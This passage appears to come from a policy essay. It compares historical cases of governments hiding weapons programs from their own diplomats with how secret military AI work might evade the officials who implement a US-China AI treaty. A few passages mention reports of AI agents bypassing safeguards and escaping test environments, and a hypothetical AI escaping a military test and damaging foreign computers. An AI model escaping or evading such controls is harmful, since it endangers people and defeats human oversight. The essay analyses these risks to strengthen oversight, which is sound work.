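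Mikhail Tsypkin, a scholar of the Soviet military, points out that the Soviet admissions of past deception in these years, including the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar, all came from civilian officials rather than the military.

### Nerve agents and the chemical treaty

While diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, Soviet chemists were developing a new family of nerve agents called Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, who worked at a secret Moscow laboratory, and the environmental activist Lev Fedorov exposed the program in the weekly *Moscow News* in September 1992, the same month negotiators finished the treaty's text. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* describes what happened next.

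The authorities in effect confirmed what the chemists had said by prosecuting them for revealing state secrets. The Security Ministry, successor to part of the KGB, arrested Mirzayanov and held him for 11 days before moving him to house arrest. In March 1993 the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosure a crime. Vladimir Uglev, one of the program's leading designers, then used his immunity as a local councillor to publish more, describing 15 years of work on hundreds of compounds. Security officers questioned an American reporter for three hours and searched newspaper offices.

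The secrecy inside the laboratories resembled Biopreparat's. After a leak in 1987 poisoned the chemist Andrei Zheleznyakov, KGB officers told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and made them sign a confidentiality pledge. General Anatoly Kuntsevich announced in 1982 that Moscow would not answer new American chemical weapons with similar ones of its own, but he kept developing such weapons. After the Soviet collapse, he ran the presidential committee responsible for chemical and biological disarmament. Russian diplomats would have depended largely on him to learn what the country had to declare.

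Waller was campaigning for the scientists, and he writes only that Russia's elected leaders "apparently" did not know about the program. He offers no evidence about the diplomats in Geneva. The program also wasn't illegal in the way Biopreparat was, because the chemical treaty did not take effect until 1997. But because of the secrecy, the negotiators left the Novichok agents off the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Member states added them only in 2019, after the attempted murder of a former Russian spy in England. The treaty's general ban had always covered the agents, but governments had no routine duty to declare them until they were listed.

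### American and South African cases

Nixon's ban covered toxins from February 1970, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a storeroom in Washington. Officials found it in 1975 while reviewing the agency's past activities, and Senator Frank Church's committee on intelligence abuses held public hearings on it that September. Richard Helms, who had been CIA director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the agency to comply with the ban, but there was no written order to destroy the toxin. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, acknowledged that he had decided to keep it.

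American diplomats therefore signed the BWC in 1972, and their government ratified it in 1975, while a stock that the president had given up remained a short drive from the State Department. So few people knew about the stock that nobody had to deceive the diplomats. The quantity was tiny compared with Soviet stocks, and a laboratory might have justified some of it as protective research. But the case shows that even a president's order can fail if nobody checks that it was carried out.

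American diplomats also had to deal with a false story that their own government was spreading. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive program. According to Leitenberg, other agencies didn't know about these messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

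For about a year and a half, American negotiators worked toward a biological weapons treaty while another part of their government was telling the Soviet Union that the American renunciation was a lie. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, thought the messages might have encouraged the Soviet expansion. Leitenberg disagrees, and the dates give him some support, because the operation ended months before the expansion, which he places at the end of 1971. But Soviet officials could easily have remembered the messages.

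The American biodefense projects of the late 1990s are harder to classify. In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless organisms. It also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described. The Bush administration said all of this was defensive and consistent with the BWC.

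Lawyers and officials in the Clinton administration had already argued about whether the BWC allowed the bomblet. The treaty's exception for protective work covers organisms, but not weapons or delivery devices designed for hostile use. Defenders of the project said that a device built to test defenses was not designed for hostile use. Critics replied that any bomblet is designed for hostile use. The critics' reading seems closer to the text, though the device carried no live agent and the government had no evident plan to use it.

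So some treaty specialists inside the US government took part in the argument, which no Soviet diplomat could have done in 1975. Those who did not know about the projects were mainly abroad, because the United States had not listed them in its yearly declarations. The report appeared six weeks after the United States rejected a verification protocol that could have brought inspectors closer to such work.

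South Africa's program, Project Coast, looks most like a small Biopreparat. The apartheid-era army began it in 1981, although South Africa had ratified the BWC in 1975. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it through front companies that appeared to do commercial research, and a small committee of senior officers supervised it. It is less clear how much the country's diplomats knew.

President F. W. de Klerk began closing South Africa's program after a 1992 internal inquiry into military intelligence. In April 1994, days before the country's first democratic election, the American and British governments protested privately, as they had in Moscow in 1990. Most of the public evidence came later. Police arrested Wouter Basson, the program's head, on drug charges in 1997 and found trunks of program documents, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission questioned the scientists in 1998.

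### What brought the programs to light

| Case | Who lacked the facts | For how long | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program | Foreign Ministry, apart from private suspicions | About 18 years, to 1990 | Pasechnik's defection and a foreign protest |
| Soviet nuclear forces | Most diplomats, including negotiators | From 1969 into the 1980s | American data; later testimony |
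| Krasnoyarsk radar | Possibly diplomats at first; not Shevardnadze by 1987 | Six years from discovery to admission | Satellites |
| Novichok agents | Elected leaders, apparently; diplomats' knowledge unknown | About 15 years, to 1992 | Mirzayanov and Fedorov |
| CIA toxins | White House and State Department | Five years | Internal search and Senate hearings |
| FBI and Army deception | Other US agencies | About 18 months after Nixon's decision | National Security Council and CIA |
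| US biodefense projects | Other treaty members | Up to four years | Newspaper reporters |
| Project Coast | Most of the government; diplomats' knowledge unclear | About a decade | Internal inquiry, arrest and public hearings |

These cases suggest that secrecy often leads governments to bypass their diplomats, and that the Soviet system and the nature of biological weapons made this last longer in the case of Biopreparat. Soviet missile negotiators lacked basic facts about lawful weapons, so the biological program's illegality cannot fully explain why diplomats were bypassed. The American cases show that the Soviet system cannot fully explain it either. But unlike the managers of Biopreparat, an American official who kept a secret in 1970 had to worry about Congress and the press.

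Outside detection shortened the secrecy about the Krasnoyarsk radar but did not end the denials. Shevardnadze admitted the violation six years after the radar was discovered. The Soviets changed their position after Washington refused to conclude new nuclear agreements, which Gorbachev badly wanted. In 1990 the Americans and British did not publicly impose any such consequence for the biological program.

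Insiders usually exposed the programs that had no telltale building. Pasechnik had to leave his country to do this safely, and Mirzayanov went to prison. The people who revealed the American toxin suffered much less, because the agency was searching its own past under pressure from Congress. In South Africa, too, an official body that could demand papers and witnesses uncovered much of the program, but only after the government that ran it had begun to give up power.

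Treaty membership did not shorten concealment in any of these cases, and unchecked declarations did little. Democracy helped, but more slowly than one might expect, since the CIA still had its toxin after Nixon left office.

Eight cases are too few to measure any of these effects, and all eight were eventually exposed. The table leaves out programs that are still hidden, so its durations probably understate how long secrecy can last. The sample is also skewed by country. American reporters and senators uncovered 11 grams of toxin and a few research projects, while a Soviet violation of that size would probably have left no public trace. The known Soviet cases are large partly because large programs produced defectors, satellite images and, in Sverdlovsk, civilian deaths. The number of American cases may therefore reflect how easily Americans could expose them more than how often their government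 broke the rules.

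## Could secret AI work bypass the officials who implement a treaty?

Secret AI work could probably bypass the officials who implement a treaty, at least for a few years, although it would be harder to hide in the United States than Biopreparat was in the Soviet Union. As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. But the United States and China have begun talks on AI risks, and their choice of negotiators gives some idea of who would be responsible for a treaty and how much those people would know.

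### Talks without limits

At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two governments discussed keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. After a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.)

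Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

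As announced, none of these steps limits what a model may do or lets either country check the other's laboratories. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Days after the Washington summit, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding".

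Several people have proposed binding rules. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes a plan from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. Framework conventions usually leave detailed limits to later agreements, so officials might have little to enforce at first.

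A much stricter plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training. Members would track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the limit, and would ban research that advances toward superintelligence. The website If Anyone Builds It has published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has a similar aim. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and offer it only as an illustration. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

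Harold Koh's theory of norm internalization depends heavily on officials. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Those efforts would need officials who can find out what their own governments are doing.

### What existing AI law leaves out

The closest thing to an AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States signed on September 5, 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap the abilities of any model. R Street Institute's *Five Promising Cybersecurity Measures from the First Ever International AI Treaty* describes it as the first binding international agreement on AI.

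Article 3 of the convention contains three large exclusions. A member need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

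The European Union's AI Act, a regional law rather than a treaty, places heavier duties on companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models. But Article 2 exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company builds or runs them. It also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers the civilian use of a model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies, but not a separate copy that only an army uses.

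The BWC had no such exemption for military laboratories, which is why the Soviet program needed cover stories. If an AI treaty copied the European exclusions, the managers of a secret military project would not have to lie about it, because they could correctly tell any diplomat who asked that the treaty did not apply. Foreign governments would have no broken promise to protest, unlike the British and American ambassadors who complained about the Soviet program in 1990.

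Governments have reasons for these exclusions. Few would let a human rights court review their air defenses, and the European Union has limited authority over its members' national security. A treaty specifically about dangerous AI could omit them, but negotiators would have to persuade defense ministries to give up an exemption they already have in both European texts.

### Who would negotiate for the United States?

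The Treasury has led the American side of the recent talks. Economic officials discussed the AI channel at a September 20 meeting in New York to prepare for the Washington summit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Diplomats had a larger role in the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. A State Department official and a White House official led the American delegation there, and a senior Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one.

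The State Department also led earlier work on military AI. In 2023 it proposed a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use that other governments could endorse. Its arms control bureau dealt with Russia and China on nuclear weapons as well. In the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary in charge of the bureau, describes a September 2023 diplomatic note to Moscow suggesting what might follow the last nuclear arms treaty.

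In July 2025 the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people in a reorganization that also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. It is unclear how many of the remaining specialists work on AI. By law, other agencies must still consult the secretary of state before they conclude an international agreement. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but an informal understanding like the one in Shenzhen would not.

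On October 4, 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Neither he nor the five other members named in news reports work for the State Department. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Bessent and Vice President JD Vance.

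If a similar group supervised a treaty, its members would be better informed than Soviet diplomats were. An intelligence director can ask about programs that an ambassador would never hear of, and Bessent could question Clayton and the Pentagon directly. But Shevardnadze sat with the men who knew about Biopreparat and still received a selective account. Clayton would also have to protect American secrets from the other country in the treaty. He is a lawyer and former financial regulator who took office only on August 3, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), so he presumably relies on the agencies' specialists for technical judgments.

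The new incident channel could test this arrangement before any treaty exists. If an AI system escaped from a military test and damaged computers abroad, an official would have to tell the other government what had happened, probably using an explanation from the agency that ran the test. Viktor Komplektov was in much the same position when he delivered the tainted-meat story in 1980.

### What could those officials see?

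Trump's main order on military and intelligence AI gives the State Department very little to do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, assigns most tasks to the secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency. The secretary of state receives the memorandum but has only one task by name, to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing findings about foreign AI threats. The Biden memorandum it replaced had assigned the department a strategy on international rules for AI.

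Agencies can use commercial models, customize them or develop their own. The memorandum calls for high-security computing centers, shared collections of models and data on secure networks, and a classified annex within 90 days. Officials must submit their testing methods to White House advisers for review at the appropriate classification level. The published text does not mention treaties, although a treaty ratified by the United States would be among the "applicable laws" that AI systems must comply with.

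Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift toward prioritizing fast adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Neither criticism shows that anyone is hiding a program from diplomats. The Biden memorandum also had a classified annex, and the State Department may well have access to the new one.

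The department also has its own intelligence bureau, whose analysts hold high clearances. The Soviet Foreign Ministry had no comparable source on Soviet weapons. But the bureau mainly studies foreign countries, and officials with clearances are entitled to information about a particular American program only if they also have a need to know.

The Pentagon would probably check its own compliance, as it does under existing arms control treaties. That could work reasonably well. The legal unit that reviewed missile defense tests in the 1980s knew what it was reviewing, unlike the chairman of the Soviet Inter-Agency Commission. Diplomats who could not see the evidence would still have to rely on the reviewers' conclusions.

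Some of the relevant systems come from well-known companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreements are public, but what the military does with the models can be secret. A diplomat who knew the commercial version of a model might not know how the classified copy differed.

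The companies may lose some influence over these copies. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes military sense, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a system during a battle. But it also means a company that discovered a treaty violation could not stop it by withdrawing the model.

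Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how such a disagreement can become public. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

No Soviet institute could have taken the 15th Directorate to court. But the case concerned what a company wanted to forbid, and did not require the Pentagon to disclose all its uses of Claude. Other companies may also have learned that insisting on limits is expensive.

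Unreleased models pose a different problem for officials, because a company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders see it. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has examined some models before release under voluntary agreements. California also requires the largest developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency services office. Officials in either office may therefore learn useful facts about an unreleased model that don't reach the people who negotiate with China.

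### What is known about China?

Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation at the September talks in New York, opposite Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. The Foreign Ministry published the Chinese account of the Washington summit, a one-page statement that Wu calls light on details. So the ministry still speaks for China on AI, but an economic official has handled at least some of the preparation.

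It is unclear which Chinese office would implement a treaty. The Foreign Ministry has an arms control department, while the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry oversee AI companies. None of them commands the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. The Foreign Ministry would need the commission's cooperation or Xi's direct support to learn about a military AI project.

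Two older episodes suggest that China's military does not always keep civilian officials informed. On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the Foreign Ministry did not confirm it until January 23. American officials wondered whether the diplomats had known in advance. In 2011 the air force first flew a new stealth fighter while the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. Gates thought the civilian leaders in the room were surprised when he asked about it. In both cases, foreigners were inferring what Chinese officials knew from their silence or their reactions, and neither episode involved AI. Xi has also tightened the party's control of the military since then.

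Chinese law has a gap similar to the European ones. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, apply to services for the public but not to an organization that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. The regulator that examines a chatbot before its launch therefore has no duty under these rules to examine a laboratory's internal system.

None of this proves that China is hiding AI work from its negotiators. Outsiders have much less evidence about who knows what in China than in the United States, where reporters can name the members of a task force within hours.

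### The Soviet conditions compared

Five conditions made it easy to keep Soviet diplomats uninformed. The table gives a judgment on whether each holds for AI at the end of 2026.

| Soviet condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian cover for military work | Partly: the military use of civilian models is public, but the details can be secret | Possible; the extent is unclear |
| A treaty without inspection | Yes, in that the agreements so far include no announced checks | Yes, for the same reason |
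| Program staff as the only experts | No for AI in general; possibly for a particular secret system | No for AI in general; outside experts are less free to speak |
| Separate clearance | Yes | Yes for state secrets; the rules for AI projects are unclear |
| Leaders who delegate | Partly | Unclear |

Biopreparat made medicines, which gave its institutes a civilian reason to own fermenters. An AI company needs no such disguise, because it sells its models to civilians and the same data center can serve a bank and an army. A treaty that limited the scale of training would make this less of a problem than it was under the Biological Weapons Convention, because a training run above the limit would be a violation whatever its purpose, while inspectors of a germ laboratory had to judge what the work was for. A ban on particular military uses would again require inspectors to judge purpose.

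Unlike the BWC, several of the published proposals for an AI treaty make verification a central part of the agreement, but governments have not accepted them. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies the intrusiveness of monitoring as a likely obstacle even when states negotiate in good faith. The Soviet Union and the United States dropped even the British draft's modest complaint procedure from the BWC, and cutting similar provisions might be the simplest way to finish an AI treaty quickly.

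When Smidovich doubted the story about Omutninsk, everyone in the room who could have answered him worked for the program. An American official who doubted a claim about AI could consult universities, rival companies or former employees. These experts could judge whether the claim was technically plausible, but they would not know what a particular classified system had done last month. The people who did know might all work for the agency under suspicion or its supplier.

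The United States has special access programs, which limit information to named people, on top of the usual secrecy rules. For the most sensitive of these programs, the defense secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress and inform only the leaders of the defense committees. This differs from the Soviet system, because those legislators belong to a separate branch of government and often to the opposition party. But a treaty official in another department could still be told nothing.

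**Delegation.** Brezhnev left military questions to the generals. Trump has taken a visible interest in AI, and the task force reports to him and his chief of staff. But he has left much of the safety work to companies through the voluntary agreement, and NSPM-11 leaves most of the detailed guidance to the agencies that use the technology. Xi has shown interest in AI by personally taking part in the talks with Trump, but we can't infer from this how much he knows about individual projects.

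### Would the secret keep?

An American AI program would probably leak sooner than Biopreparat did, because most of the people who can build frontier models work for private companies, can change jobs and can talk to a lawyer. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Reporters revealed the work in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest, and by June Google had decided not to renew the contract.

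Legislators, courts and reporters make exposure more likely, as the cases of the CIA's toxin and bomblet showed. A company's rivals watch its hiring and purchases. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to conceal completely.

These protections are weaker than they look, though. Starting in 2001, telephone companies gave the National Security Agency bulk records of Americans' calls. *USA Today* reported the collection in 2006, but the government confirmed it only in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents. Three months before the leak, the director of national intelligence had denied at a Senate hearing that the agency knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. The government went years without acknowledging a program that affected most of the population, despite the presence of private companies, a free press and Congress.

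An AI project could also be far smaller than the Soviet program. A trained model is a set of computer files, so a small team can copy it onto a secure network and adapt it for a forbidden purpose with much less computing than the original training needed. AI systems now do much of the programming, which may reduce the number of people who have to know about the project. A government could also make an undeclared model through distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. NSPM-11 treats foreign use of distillation as a security threat.

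Commercial secrecy helps hide such work. AI companies already restrict what employees may see and say, because a rival could profit from the details of a training method. A guard at the door or a refusal to answer questions would therefore attract less suspicion than it did at a supposed pesticide factory in Omutninsk. Companies would also have an honest reason to resist inspectors, as Pfizer did in 1994.

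AI accidents may also be less revealing. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk left evidence in the bodies of the people it killed. The American Bazaar mentions reports of AI agents bypassing safeguards and escaping their testing environments, so an AI accident could also expose a secret project. But the agency responsible would usually hold the logs, and investigators might find it hard to trace the damage to a model they did not know existed.

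AI advances so quickly that even a short period of secrecy is valuable. Biopreparat needed more than a decade to develop its new weapons, so a leak after three years would have come early. Today's most capable AI model may be well behind the leaders after one year. If the press and legislature exposed a forbidden AI project within three years, that would be fast by historical standards, but it could still be too late for the officials who were supposed to prevent the project.

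On balance, the differences help treaty officials most when the forbidden work is large. A government would struggle to build and run a large undeclared training center without telling the many people who supply its chips, power and staff, though in China fewer of those people could safely speak out. The officials would be much more likely to miss a modified copy of a lawful model on a classified network. They would know the original model's name and might use it at work, but would have no reason to suspect the copy existed.

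## What could keep those officials informed?

Five measures could help keep treaty officials informed about secret work: a legal right of access, declarations with personal liability, oversight by legislatures and inspectors general, protected reporting by insiders, and checks by other states. Checks by other states would have had the best chance of exposing Biopreparat, because the Soviet government controlled nearly everything the other four depend on. For AI, such checks should be good at finding a large secret computing center but poor at finding a modified copy of a lawful model. To learn about a copy like that, officials would depend mostly on their right of access in their own country and on reports from insiders.

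### An office with a right of access

A law could create a treaty office whose staff have clearance for every secret program and may enter sites, read budgets and question employees without the managers' permission. Because officials cannot ask about a program they have never heard of, agencies would also have to give the office a full list of projects that might fall under the treaty, and leaving one off would have to be an offense. The office would also need its own engineers. Otherwise its head would have to rely on people with a stake in the programs for every answer, as Vladimir Petrovsky did at the Inter-Agency Commission.

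An office with these powers would probably have found Biopreparat quickly. Gosplan had a department for the program's budget and the VPK had a directorate that monitored its projects, so the office could have started with the files of either. But it is hard to imagine Brezhnev's Politburo creating such an office, or the military obeying it. Even in 1992, after Yeltsin had banned the program by decree, his deputy foreign minister had to rely on Biopreparat's own account of what it was doing.

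The main objection is that officials who are given access must promise secrecy. An official who found a violation could discuss it only with other cleared people, who might already know about it and approve. Viktor Karpov knew that the 1990 reply was false and signed it anyway. The law could partly solve this by requiring the office to certify each year that the country was complying, and by letting the head of the office refuse. Outsiders would notice a missing certificate, and the refusal would not reveal any technical secrets.

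Security agencies would add that treaty officials are obvious targets for spies because they regularly meet foreigners. This is a fair concern, and a reason to separate the staff who inspect secret programs from those who negotiate abroad. The negotiators would learn only whether their country was complying, which is still more than Soviet diplomats were told.

The nearest American proposal, the SAFE AI Act, concerns AI companies. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of it on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and by early December it was a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as the strongest of three federal bills on frontier AI. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models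 before release or internal use, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organizations.

Evaluators inside a company could give officials information about unreleased models that they now lack, but the new regulator, in the Commerce Department, would still have to pass it on to the people who talk to China. It is also unclear whether the evaluators could keep track of a model once the Pentagon had copied it onto a classified network.

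### Declarations with a name on them

The BWC's yearly declarations come from governments as a whole, so no individual is held responsible for a false one. A treaty could instead require the head of each program to sign a declaration of its work, and a minister to sign one for the whole country. Anyone who knowingly signed a false declaration could be imprisoned. Similarly, after the accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the chief executives of American companies personally certify their companies' financial reports.

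Signatures did not stop the Soviet denials. When the 1990 reply lacked Shevardnadze's signature, officials had Karpov sign it instead. A rule requiring the foreign minister to sign would have prevented the substitution and forced Shevardnadze to decide whether to sign. He might have refused, but that August he gave Baker much the same denial in person. A prosecution might also have gone to the special courts that handled cases about the weapons facilities.

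A law that punishes only knowing falsehoods protects people who avoid finding out the truth. Petrovsky could have signed almost anything with a clear conscience as long as he never asked whether it was true. Signers should therefore have to describe what they checked, and the people who run the programs should sign first, because they can't claim ignorance of their own work.

Even then, the government would have to prosecute its own officials, often over classified facts. In 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate an inaccurate denial about Americans' telephone records. Lying to Congress is a crime, but Clapper later described the answer as a mistake, and nobody charged him. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an official knew a statement was false when the evidence is in his own agency's files.

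For AI, current American proposals put most of the liability on companies. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties. These would deter executives less than the threat of prison, because a large company can treat a fine as a cost of business.

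Audits would make it harder for executives to claim ignorance, because they would have received the auditor's report. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But auditing a company would not require a general to sign a statement about a classified model.

### Legislatures and inspectors general

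Legislatures control funding and can demand papers and witnesses. Inspectors general monitor an agency from within, have access to its records, and report to both its head and the legislature.

The Soviet Union had no equivalent, because its parliament only approved what the party had already decided. The closest thing to an inspector general's investigation was the inquiry Yeltsin ordered in 1992, which cleared Pasechnik's old institute. A parliament with real power might have done better, though the American record is mixed. Senator Church's committee questioned the CIA about its toxin only after the agency had found the toxin in its own storeroom.

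Legislators who learn a secret usually cannot pass it on. Senator Ron Wyden, who asked Clapper about the telephone records, already knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong. Secrecy rules kept him from correcting it in public, so the committee's knowledge did not reach officials in other departments. Inspectors general are vulnerable because they serve under the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including the Pentagon's.

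Oversight of this kind could still help with military AI, where a company's auditors would see little. In the draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027, a House subcommittee has proposed a program for reporting and analyzing AI incidents inside the Defense Department. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes the program as the first of its kind. It would protect people who make reports, though many of its details are vague.

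If the officials who run the new US-China incident channel also received these reports, they could compare them with the responsible agency's explanation.

### Insiders who can report to an international body

The BWC gave scientists no one to report their concerns to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI treaty could do better. Employees would see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared. They would also meet the treaty's inspectors regularly and in person, which would make it harder for a government to stop a worried employee from contacting them. Inspectors could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Reports would be private and cover only compliance with the treaty, so that they did not leak commercial or military secrets.

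Showing staff the declarations could have made a difference in the Soviet program, where Pasechnik and others said they had not known the work was illegal. A scientist at Zagorsk with F clearance who read the 1987 declaration would have known it was false, because it presented his institute as defensive.

Reporting it would have been much harder for him, since the KGB would have watched any meeting with a foreigner. An international office might have helped a scientist who was already abroad, as Pasechnik was, by giving him somewhere to go other than a rival government. Moscow would also have found it harder to dismiss his evidence as Western propaganda. But few of Pasechnik's colleagues could travel.

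How much protection a state gets from keeping the group small can be shown with a simple calculation. This is an illustration, because nobody knows the real chance that an insider will disclose a secret. Suppose that each person who knows has the same chance p of disclosing it in any year, and that each decides independently. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, and n people all stay silent for several years with probability (1 − p)^(n × years). The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore:

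1 − (1 − p)^(n × years)

The table uses a p of 1 in 10,000 and two time spans: seventeen years, the time from the BWC's signing to Pasechnik's defection, and three years, which is closer to the period in which exposing an AI project would still matter. Two rows use the number of contributors that Baker and colleagues counted in the published credits of well-known models.

| People who know | Chance of disclosure in 3 years | Chance in 17 years |
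|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 287 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | 8% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 82% |
| 1,254 (Google's Gemini) | 31% | 88% |

If all 65,000 people in the Soviet program had known its purpose and had this chance of disclosing it, somebody would almost certainly have done so within a year. But it took 17 years for a senior scientist to tell the outside world. Fear and the travel ban presumably made the chance much lower for most people, and because of compartmentalization, far fewer than 65,000 had anything definite to disclose. If Vector's clearance rate held across Biopreparat, about 210 people there officially knew the purpose, and the formula gives a 30 percent chance that at least one of them would disclose it within 17 years.

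The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same events affect everyone in a program. A crackdown frightens all the staff at once, and a political thaw may embolden all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the state scares everybody into silence, and that otherwise each insider's yearly risk of disclosing is 2 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a disclosure by any of 1,000 insiders over 17 years falls from 82 percent to about 48 percent. A large group is therefore less likely to produce a disclosure than the formula suggests. Managers also choose the members of a small group for their loyalty, so the 5 percent estimate for the group of 30 may be too high.

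Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a few well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance, and that AI itself may reduce the number of people a project needs. As one countermeasure, they mention requiring automated AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that behavior, but that person would be another human witness.

The main objection to an international channel is that a government would be inviting its employees to tell foreigners about secret work, which is usually a crime. An employee may also misunderstand a lawful project, and a rival's intelligence service could use the meetings to recruit spies. Limiting reports to violations of the treaty reduces these risks, but an employee would still have to mention a secret program to report that it broke the treaty's rules.

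American law does not reliably protect AI employees who warn their own government. There is no single federal whistleblower law, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The main federal statute covers government employees, and the laws that protect private workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal, so an employee may have no violation to report.

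Contracts can make speaking up expensive too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

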